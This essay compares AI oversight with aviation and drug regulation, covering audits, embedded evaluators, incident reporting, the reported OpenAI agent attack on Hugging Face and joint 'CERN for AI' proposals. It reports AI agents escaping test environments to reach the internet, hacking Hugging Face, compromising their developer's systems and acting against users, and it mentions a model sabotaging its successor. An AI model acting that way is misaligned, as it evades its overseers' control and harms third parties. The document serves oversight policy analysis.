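Auditors at different levels would check a claim such as "our monitoring system covers every AI agent we use internally" in different ways. A level 1 auditor might read a description of the monitoring system and test the version the company provides. A level 2 auditor might also interview the engineers and search internal records for agents that the system missed. To reach level 4, the auditors would need a way to detect agents that the company had deliberately kept out of the records, perhaps by accounting for all its computing power.

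The audit levels, like those of Common Criteria certificates for secure software, describe the depth of the check, not the safety of the product. An excellent level 2 audit could find that a company's security is terrible, but headlines would probably confuse the audit's level with its result.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. ICAO's problem with old scores would be far worse in AI, because developers keep changing their models.

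### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, backed the idea of embedding outside evaluators. With employee-like access, these evaluators could follow a model through training, testing and internal use, instead of seeing it for a few days before release.

Tests just before release come too late to prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes another danger: a model in internal use might sabotage its successor. Whether it succeeds depends partly on the company's monitoring and on how staff respond to warnings, which an outside evaluator cannot see. Apollo tests models for signs that they are deceiving their developers and has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake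 in the idea, but the argument about timing is sound.

A second article, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), suggests organising the work around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends starting with how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. The evaluators would work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and have a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

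The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September says such evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, except to customers' private data. They should be able to talk to employees one-to-one and go straight to the company's board. The company could remove secrets from a report before publication, but only for a limited time and for reasons such as security or privacy. Access alone would not make the evaluators independent. The letter also deals with ownership and payment, and asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

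The last condition is the hardest to meet while the developer is paying.

### When the tested firm pays

In aviation and medicines, too, companies pay to be checked. EASA and the EMA get most of their income from industry fees, and fees pay for a large part of the FDA's work on drugs. The FAA relies mainly on taxes, although manufacturers pay the salaries of the engineers who make findings on its behalf.

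A drug company seeking US approval cannot switch to another regulator if it dislikes the FDA's reviewers. It owes the fee whether or not the agency approves the drug, and the reviewers keep their jobs if they reject it. An AI developer usually chooses its evaluator, negotiates what the evaluator will see, and can hire someone else next time.

Fees can still influence a public agency. The FDA's fees came with deadlines for its decisions, and in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their analysis. If they were right, hurrying the reviewers caused the harm, and AI evaluators who have four days to test a model may face the same risk.

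The best evidence on how payment affects private auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution and could choose whom to hire. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 of these factories, published in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories reduced their pollution.

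The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also easier than evaluating an AI model. But all the changes would be possible in AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a government or an independent body could use it to assign evaluators and have others repeat part of their work.

How much rechecking would be enough depends on how much an evaluator needs each client. Suppose that an honest but damaging report would lose it one developer's business, and that it would lose all its business if a recheck exposed a misleading report. If it cared only about money, it would be honest as long as

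chance of exposure > revenue from that developer ÷ total revenue

An evaluator with five equal clients would benefit financially from being honest only if the chance of exposure were above one in five. An evaluator with a single client would gain nothing by being honest unless exposure was certain. Most evaluators care about more than money, but the calculation shows why embedding is risky. Embedding takes a large team and long contracts, and the industry has only a handful of possible clients.

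An auditor's other business with a client makes this worse. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts. Congress then banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, though companies still pay their own auditors. It also created a board that inspects audit firms and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms.

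### Anthropic and Accenture

In mid-September, Anthropic announced the first embedded evaluation, in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture are to have employee-like access. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, and NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this possible conflict of interest. The arrangement appears to break the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. NPR's article, published about two weeks after the announcement, reported no findings from the evaluation.

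Evaluators that take no fees can have conflicts too. METR, a non-profit, has disclosed that AI companies give it access to unreleased models and some free computing power, though it accepts no other payment from them. It says these benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the companies, and it shares a building with others who work there. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

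METR's disclosures let a reader judge how much weight to give its findings. Anthropic and Accenture could do the same by publishing what the evaluators may see, who approves their reports, and how much Accenture earns from its other work with Anthropic. A government thinking of relying on the results would want this information, and would probably also want some of the work repeated by a second evaluator, one that Anthropic had not chosen.

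## Reporting and investigating accidents

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Pilots and controllers understood the same instruction differently. An audit of either airline would probably have missed this, but a report of the United near miss could have alerted the TWA crew to it.

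### Getting people to report

Aviation law requires people to report certain events, including some that hurt nobody. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explains that an accident involves death or substantial damage, while an incident makes an accident much more likely. A small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out, but an accident if it burns them first. In the EU, pilots, controllers and engineers have 72 hours to report listed kinds of incident to their employer, which has another 72 hours to tell the regulator. The reports go into a shared European database without people's names. EASA's *AI for Safety Data Management* states that the agency itself has contributed 45,220 occurrences.

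People are less willing to report their own mistakes. After the TWA crash the FAA set up a voluntary reporting scheme, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the work. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude can report it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, whose analysts may phone with questions. They then return the part of the form with the pilot's name as proof of the report and keep the rest in a public database. They also alert the FAA and airlines to urgent hazards.

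The FAA has promised not to use these reports for enforcement. If it learns of the mistake some other way, it will still waive the penalty, provided the pilot reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no violation in the past five years. Accidents and crimes do not qualify. The system has received more than two million reports and now gets around 100,000 a year, but these figures can't show how often mistakes happen because reporting is voluntary.

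This approach is called "just culture". SKYbrary's *Just Culture Manifesto* defines it as protecting people whose actions were in keeping with their training and experience, but not those responsible for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. A pilot who misreads a cluttered chart should be safe from punishment, unlike one who flies drunk. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, makes the same distinction in *Just Culture*. Cases in between are harder to decide, and staff will report only if they trust whoever decides them.

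In a just culture, people can report honest mistakes without being punished, but aviation companies do not always practise this. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends just culture to organisations that build AI, but cites Boeing, maker of the 737 MAX, as a company whose culture encouraged unsafe design. Other fields often have no legal protection for people who report mistakes. *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025), a preprint based on interviews with fifteen laboratory workers and five aviation workers, found the laboratory workers extremely reluctant to report.

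### An inquiry under Annex 13

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, Singapore would have to open an investigation if the Airbus in the earlier example crashed while landing there. The United States, where the airline is based, and France, where Airbus built the aircraft, could each appoint a representative with access to the wreckage, the records and the witnesses. These representatives could bring advisers from the airline and Airbus because the companies know the aircraft best, but Singapore's investigators would run the inquiry.

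Annex 13 requires the investigating authority to be independent of the aviation regulator, whose own decisions may have contributed to the crash. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation told The Straits Times that the purpose of an investigation is to find out what happened and prevent a recurrence, not to assign blame or liability. The investigators should publish a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if they can. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, Fortune (2025) reported that full American investigations typically take a year or more.

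Witnesses will say less if they expect a prosecutor to read their statements, so Annex 13 restricts the use of interviews and cockpit recordings outside the investigation. A court or other authority can still release them if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. American law keeps the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, out of lawsuits for damages, though lawyers can use the facts it collects.

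Technology can also weaken this protection. Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) describes how people used AI tools to reconstruct cockpit sound from images of its frequencies, which the NTSB had published after a UPS crash. One person did this in about ten minutes. The NTSB took down its public files on every crash while it reviewed them.

The investigators finish by making recommendations. They can't order anyone to follow them, but a government that receives one from abroad has 90 days to say what it will do or why it will do nothing. If the regulator in the country where the aircraft was designed then orders a repair, it must tell every country it knows to have that type on its register, so a crash in Singapore can lead to a repair in Brazil within weeks.

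Reports and recommendations achieve nothing if the regulator ignores them. FAA officials received warnings about helicopter traffic near the airport in the years before the Washington collision. According to Fortune, the NTSB's chairwoman publicly told the FAA to "do better". The head of a department inside the FAA would have found it much harder to criticize the agency publicly.

### How much safer flying became

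Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres estimated in 2024 that the risk of death for passengers on commercial flights fell from about one in 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a drop of about 97%.

Reporting explains only part of the fall in fatal accidents. Over the same period, airlines bought more reliable engines, trained crews in better simulators, and installed equipment that warns pilots of high ground and other aircraft. Fatal accident rates for jets had also fallen steeply before NASA received its first report. Investigations helped bring about some of the improvements, such as the ground-warning equipment that the FAA made compulsory after the TWA crash, so even a complete record of the changes would not show how much each one contributed. There is also no comparable group of countries that flew the new aircraft without investigating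 accidents.

### Finding a side effect

Medicines regulators usually start with a patient who took a drug and later became ill, perhaps for some other reason, and they seldom have physical evidence comparable to an aircraft's wreckage. A doctor can report a suspected reaction without proof that the drug caused it. A basic report needs only an identifiable patient, someone to contact, a drug and a reaction. Companies generally have fifteen days to report serious cases.

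National regulators send their reports on to WHO's database, VigiBase, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs. It holds more than 40 million reports from over 150 countries. To find a possible new side effect, called a signal, analysts first compare the number of reports that name both a drug and a reaction with the number they would expect if the two were unrelated:

Expected reports = reports naming the drug × reports naming the reaction ÷ all reports

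Suppose that 20,000 of 40 million reports name a new drug and 40,000 name liver failure. Analysts would expect 20 reports to name both. If they find 100, the combination is five times as common as expected. Uppsala uses a measure that gives less weight to very small numbers:

Information component = log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]

The result here is about 2.3. A single report where analysts expected 0.01 would be a hundred times the expected number, but it would score only 1.6. Experts then read the reports behind a high score. They check whether the illness began after the first dose, whether the patient was taking other drugs, and whether the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again.

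The method works best for rare and distinctive reactions. Doctors see so many heart attacks that few would have thought to blame the painkiller rofecoxib for one. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after five years on sale, when a clinical trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of reactions never reached the reporting system. The figure was still 85% in studies of particular serious reactions. If 94% of reactions went unreported, sixty reports would mean about a thousand cases. But regulators can't rely on that calculation, because reporting varies from drug to drug and rises after publicity. They also often don't know how many people took the drug. AI developers do know how often people use their models, so they could turn a count of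 failures into a rate.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, thinks this kind of drug monitoring is the right model for tracking what AI systems can do after release. It examines the product in actual use, and the regulator can collect the reports itself instead of depending on a company that may have reason to withhold them. But patients and doctors mostly look for illness, whereas *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that harms from general-purpose models can take many forms, in many settings, and may be of a kind nobody anticipated.

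### What AI developers have to report

Most public collections of AI incidents depend on volunteers. The AI Incident Database began by imitating aviation's records, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the database lacks the investigators that aviation has. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that such databases contain only what someone has published or chosen to submit. Governments have started to require developers to report incidents.

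| Law | What counts | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
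| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The EU's two duties to report serious incidents, one for high-risk AI systems and one for general-purpose models, are easy to confuse. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* stresses that the Commission's draft guidance covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gives August 2026 as the start date for the first duty, but the EU has postponed its main rules on high-risk systems, so this duty will have little to apply to until December 2027. The duty for general-purpose models is already in force.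 Under the code of practice, it covers a model's whole life, including testing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has widely criticised the Act's definition of a serious incident as vague. For instance, companies have to work out what it means for a system to cause harm "indirectly". A bigger weakness, compared with aviation, is that the definition covers only events that cause harm. The OECD has a separate term, "hazard", for an event that could plausibly have led to harm. The European Commission (2025) wants its reporting to fit the OECD's framework where possible, but developers have no clear duty to report a model that escapes from a test and does no damage.

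California's law comes closer to covering near misses. It covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Jacobs's *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* describes the law as covering autonomous cyberattacks, but the statute ties that category to disasters with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

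Illinois relies more on outside auditors. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the state's audit law as the first of its kind. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, whether or not AI was involved. The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

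Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026 and said it suspected an AI agent acting on its own, but it did not learn whose agent it was until the following week, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible, and it gave further details at a security conference in early August.

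On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's report said that by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team had noticed models reaching the internet. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reported that the company conceded some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In aviation, what the team saw in May would have been an incident to report and investigate.

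Two METR employees and one Redwood employee did the outside investigation. Its terms, set out in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), differ from Annex 13's in almost every respect.

| | Annex 13 | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry | The state where the accident happened | OpenAI, by agreement |
| Scope | Whatever the investigators think relevant | Seven agreed questions about 26 June to 13 July |
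| Access | Wreckage, records and witnesses | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and nine OpenAI researchers, but no use of the main model |
| Publication | The investigators decide, after other states comment | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Recommendations | Governments must reply within 90 days | OpenAI's plans to fix the problems were out of scope |
| Time | Often a year or more | Six days on site; report six weeks after the attack |

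OpenAI was fairly generous within these limits. It invited the investigators for two days, then asked them back twice and gave them more data. METR used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, and it reported that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions without this being noted in the report. An air accident inquiry would rarely have published so much so soon.

But OpenAI had excluded some of the most important subjects from the outside investigation. The investigators could not assess its safeguards, its response, or the agents' compromise of its own systems after 13 July. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that this compromise was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face in judging the incident's seriousness. OpenAI's own report did not make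 up for these omissions. Mowshowitz's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) criticises it for containing little reflection on decision-making or safety culture. An NTSB investigator would have started by interviewing the people who received the warning in May. Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly explained why that warning did not lead to a stronger response.

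There was also too much evidence for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous" about the reasoning it was supposed to examine. Investigators with more time could have checked more by hand, or used another company's model.

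METR had asked for more access before it began. In a July proposal, it asked that outside experts be able to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It had already documented 44 cases of agents at several companies acting against their users' intentions. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Now Institute, told The Indian Express that investigators get access to aircraft and nuclear systems even though the makers of those systems also have secrets to protect.

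METR worried that its report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and says this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though not its conclusions. A government investigator with a legal right of entry would not have this concern. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong suggested requiring such access by law once an incident passes a set level of severity. That rule seems sensible, since investigators would not have to negotiate with the company after each incident.

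### Should a report protect the company?

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of missing or ignoring earlier signs (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), which is close to what OpenAI had conceded in August. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has been open about the incident. Lawyers at other companies may conclude from the suit that it is safer to write less about such incidents.

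Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a developer *D* in lawsuits and lost business. If it stays silent, the incident has a chance *q* of coming out anyway, and the developer then pays *D* plus a penalty *P* for concealment. A developer that cared only about money would report if

*D* < *q* × (*D* + *P*)

If disclosure costs $10 million (*D*) and the chance of discovery is one in five (*q*), the penalty would have to exceed $40 million to make concealment more expensive than disclosure. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which would be enough only if the chance of discovery were above about 91%. Lawmakers can increase the penalty, make discovery more likely, or make disclosure less costly.

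Ansari summarises Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should make AI incidents less risky to report by separating reports from liability, as aviation does, and should create independent bodies to investigate incidents. Ansari adds that without separate investigators, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) also recommends the European aviation rules as a model, because they combine a duty to report with protection for the person reporting. But removing names would protect AI companies much less than pilots, because only a handful of companies could have written a report about an unreleased frontier model, while any of hundreds of thousands of pilots could have written one about a missed altitude.

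The main objection to immunity is that a pilot and an AI company have different reasons for taking risks. A pilot who makes a mistake may die and seldom profits. A company can gain months on its competitors by testing a dangerous model in a weak environment, and immunity would let it keep that gain while others bore the harm. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that after OpenAI's first disclosure, the AI safety campaigner David Krueger told people not to celebrate the company for admitting what it had done. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that people had decided to switch off the safeguards, and that talk of an AI acting on its own deflects some of the blame from the company.

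The objection is convincing against full immunity, which aviation doesn't offer. NASA's scheme waives penalties for individuals, and the European rules mainly protect employees. Crash victims can still sue an airline or a manufacturer with evidence they gather themselves, and Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge over the 737 MAX. Regroup Playbook, which argues for an "ICAO for AI", therefore overstates the protection when it says that airlines and manufacturers can report without fear that their disclosures will be used against them in court.

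An AI law could follow the same division. It could protect the engineer who reports a model reaching the internet, and keep reports of harmless near misses out of court if the company files them promptly. The company would still be liable for any harm it caused, and would lose the protection if it hid an incident or was grossly negligent. OpenAI's case shows how hard it can be to judge gross negligence. Developers often switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do, but OpenAI carried on testing after its staff had seen models get out in May. A court would need to know who received that warning and what they did about it. METR's terms did not cover those questions.

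## Building AI together: common computing and research centres

In aviation and medicine, companies build the products and governments check them. Some people want governments to build AI as well, because frontier models now cost more than most countries can afford or because they don't want a few companies to control them. Approval regimes offer little guidance on how to do that, but governments and rival firms have built other expensive things together.

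### A laboratory, an aircraft maker and a library of molecules

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was founded in 1954 because European physicists wanted to compete with the Americans and no European country could pay for the accelerators alone. It began with 12 member states and had 23 by 2024, when its former director-general Christopher Llewellyn Smith described how it works in Microsoft's collection on global governance.

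Each member pays in proportion to its net national income, up to a maximum share. Most decisions formally need two-thirds of the members, with one vote each, but the finance committee's recommendations also need the support of members that pay 70% of the budget. Germany and Britain together pay about a third, so they can jointly prevent smaller members from outvoting them on spending. Admitting new members and approving major projects require a unanimous vote.

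CERN's members pay in cash, and it buys what it needs through open bidding, with some help for firms in countries that have won less than their share of contracts. The members of ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France, mostly contribute parts instead. In some cases suppliers in several countries make the same large component, and each has to pay to set up production. An AI centre would mainly need computing power, so cash would suit it too. But much of the money would go to a few American chip companies rather than back to the members' industries.

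CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. These rules are much easier to follow with a new particle than with a model that can break into computer networks. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield calls this difference a serious flaw in the comparison with CERN.

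Airbus is a better precedent for building a product to sell. French and German firms founded it in 1970 with their governments' support, and Spanish and British firms joined later. Britain made the wings, Germany much of the fuselage and Spain parts of the tail, and workers in Toulouse assembled most of the aircraft. Government loans helped Airbus break into a market that American companies dominated.

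Dividing the work between countries caused problems even after the partners combined their Airbus operations in a single company in 2001. Engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse used different versions of the same design software for the A380, and when the German wiring reached Toulouse, it didn't fit. This contributed to delivery delays of about two years. But the partners never certified their own aircraft, which was the job of national regulators and later of EASA.

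Drug companies share work at a much earlier stage. In 1999 ten of them and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, agreed to fund a map of common differences in human DNA, which they published for anyone to use. The map helped every company look for drugs without giving any of them a product. Since 2008 the EU and the European drug industry have jointly funded larger projects. In one, seven companies put about 300,000 compounds into a common library for researchers to search for possible medicines. The companies still developed and tested their own drugs. AI developers could similarly share methods for detecting deceptive models while keeping their model weights private.

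### Computing power for researchers

Proposals for building AI together differ mainly in what the partners would share.

| What they share | Members | Cost | Who controls the weights | Public money so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 18 EU countries, for the largest planned sites | About €30 billion, mostly private | Whoever trains the model | About €1 billion from the EU, with national money to match |
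| A public laboratory | EU countries and like-minded partners | €30–35 billion over three years | The laboratory | None for a single laboratory; several hundred million euros for a looser network |
| A frontier developer among allies | The United States, its allies and companies | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Mainly the US government | None |
| The world's only frontier developer | All states that sign up | No agreed budget | The joint body | None |

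Only the sharing of computing power has moved far beyond proposals. The EU and other European countries buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) and divide the computing time. Its fastest machine, JUPITER in Germany, cost about €500 million and ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second machine of its class is due in 2027. EuroHPC also has 19 "AI factories", centres that give startups and researchers computing time and technical help.

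In February 2025 the European Commission announced much larger sites, called AI gigafactories. It invited bids for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives the budget as up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment. Four medium-sized sites could each get €500 million from the EU, and three large ones €1 billion each, with national governments matching these sums. Most of this money depends on a second phase of building. The EU's share of the first phase is

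4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion

*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) gives the same figure for the money committed. The other €4 billion has to come from the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have not yet agreed.

The gigafactories may also be smaller than their name suggests. In December 2025 the European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025) defined a gigafactory as having more than 100,000 advanced AI processors. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that the call for bids instead measures size against Europe's most powerful AI factory. A medium-sized site must start with at least as many advanced processors as that factory and then triple in capacity, while a large one must reach at least four times the factory's level. If that factory is JUPITER,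 which has about 24,000 processors, the minimum would be around 72,000 for a medium-sized site and 96,000 for a large one.

An informal call had drawn 77 proposals, but companies have been slow to make formal bids. In October the deadline moved from 12 November to 3 December because nobody had bid, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The deadline for the large sites has since moved again, to 30 December. Presse Augsburg's *Bericht* cites a newspaper report that Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos have left one planned German bid. Other groups are still preparing bids. Spain's government has joined with Catalonia and several companies, and a group led by the telecoms firm Telia wants to spread one gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.

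The difficulty is partly money and partly demand. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relies on unnamed participants and industry experts, reports that very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The rules split capacity equally between training models and running them, but the experts estimate that about 30% of current demand is for training and 70% for running. Public money also covers only the chips, so investors must pay for buildings, staff and electricity.

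EuroHPC provides machines but does not own the models that people train on them. The Commission is also backing one model directly. In June it chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. If the consortium publishes the weights, as Meta did with a model of about that size in 2024, nobody will control them.

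### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The phrase can mean a laboratory for AI in general, for socially useful AI, for safety research or for frontier models. A safety laboratory would be the cheapest to start, because its researchers could study models that others had built.

The most detailed European plan is more ambitious. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wants a public institution that builds large, trustworthy general-purpose models. CFG's *CERN for AI* proposes one main site for the researchers and one to five computing centres, with partners from outside the EU. The laboratory would be open "where responsible" and secure "where necessary", so it would presumably publish some weights and guard others. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, paid mainly by the EU, member countries and companies. The laboratory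 would also license its technology and rent out computing power.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised a research council that would pool Europe's resources much as CERN does. The Commission has instead set up RAISE, a network of existing institutions. Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* describes the core of RAISE as €107 million in research grants, including money for models in materials science and climate research. The EU has set aside a further €600 million to buy researchers time on the gigafactories, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*, but nobody has started building them.

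Holger Hoos, an AI professor in Aachen, and his colleague Morten Irgens argue in *The European Commission is playing with words* (Science|Business) that this is not a CERN. They want a single research centre with its own staff, equipment and long-term funding. A network is enough to let a biologist in Copenhagen use a large model, but it is much less suitable for training one, which takes a stable team and thousands of processors working together for months.

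### A joint developer among allies

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier models together with companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members might include Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Canada. Several of these countries have something the United States needs. The Dutch firm ASML makes essential chip-making machines, Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and Canada has cheap electricity.

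The partners would first agree to buy the next generation of AI chips in advance, then use them to train one model as a pilot. If that went well, they would build larger computing centres and eventually absorb competing projects. Belfield expected in 2024 that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need computing centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars. If better methods made large computing centres less important, there would be much less reason to share them.

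Belfield models the project on the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who received different levels of access depending on what they paid. The computing centres would be in the United States, under the protection of American security agencies. The US government would consult the other members but make the final decisions, and members who disagreed could leave. Users in member countries could use the model over the internet, or the project could send the model's weights to licensed organisations in each country.

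Belfield compares this plan with leaving development to private companies or to one government, and ranks the allied project first on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy. It comes second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and no government has funded the idea. The F-35 is a discouraging model because it became notorious for delays and rising costs.

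### One developer for the whole world

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed going much further with a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Member states would develop advanced AI together through MAGIC and ban everyone else in the world from developing it. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as a program that reads X-rays. The consortium would keep its work very secure and divide the benefits fairly among its members.

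The proposal depends mainly on the ban, because without it MAGIC would be one more developer. But the proposal leaves aside whether governments would accept a ban and how they would enforce it. Companies that already have frontier models would have to stop developing them, and China and the United States would both have to join or at least comply.

### What three weeks of spending could buy

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, or almost $2 billion a day, according to the Financial Times's count after their first-quarter results. At that rate, the four firms would spend the equivalent of CFG's three-year budget ($35–40 billion at $1.15 to the euro) in less than three weeks, and of CERN's annual budget in about a day.

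The comparison is slightly unfair, because the firms' investment also pays for Amazon's warehouses and for computers that run existing products for customers. A public laboratory could do without most of that. But estimates of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre range from about $35 billion to $60 billion, so CFG's whole budget might pay for just one, leaving little or nothing for researchers. The laboratory might train one impressive model and then fall behind as the companies built more data centres.

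Safety research needs far less. If 10,000 advanced processors cost $50,000 each to buy and install, the total would be $500 million, or about what the four firms spend in six hours. Researchers could use the processors to retrain the same open model dozens of times, each time with a different safety method, and find out which methods withstand attempts to remove them. They could also publish the failures, which a company selling a product may prefer not to do. However, some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, and the centre would still need the developers' permission to study those models.

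A shared centre could also train specialised models for science or for languages that companies neglect, and it could keep a reasonably good open model running as a backup. When American export controls forced Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide in June, users abroad could do nothing. A European centre with its own copy of a weaker model could have kept some services going, although it would still need American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help secure chips for the gigafactories.

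### Racing, theft and slow decisions

Supporters of joint development hope it would reduce the pressure to release models before they are safe. Belfield argues that an alliance with a clear lead could spend longer on testing. That depends on other developers stopping or joining. Otherwise, if five companies are racing, a new laboratory set up by a group of governments would add a sixth competitor. Europe's projects so far are openly competitive. At the conference that launched RAISE, a Commission official said the aim was to outpace the United States and China.

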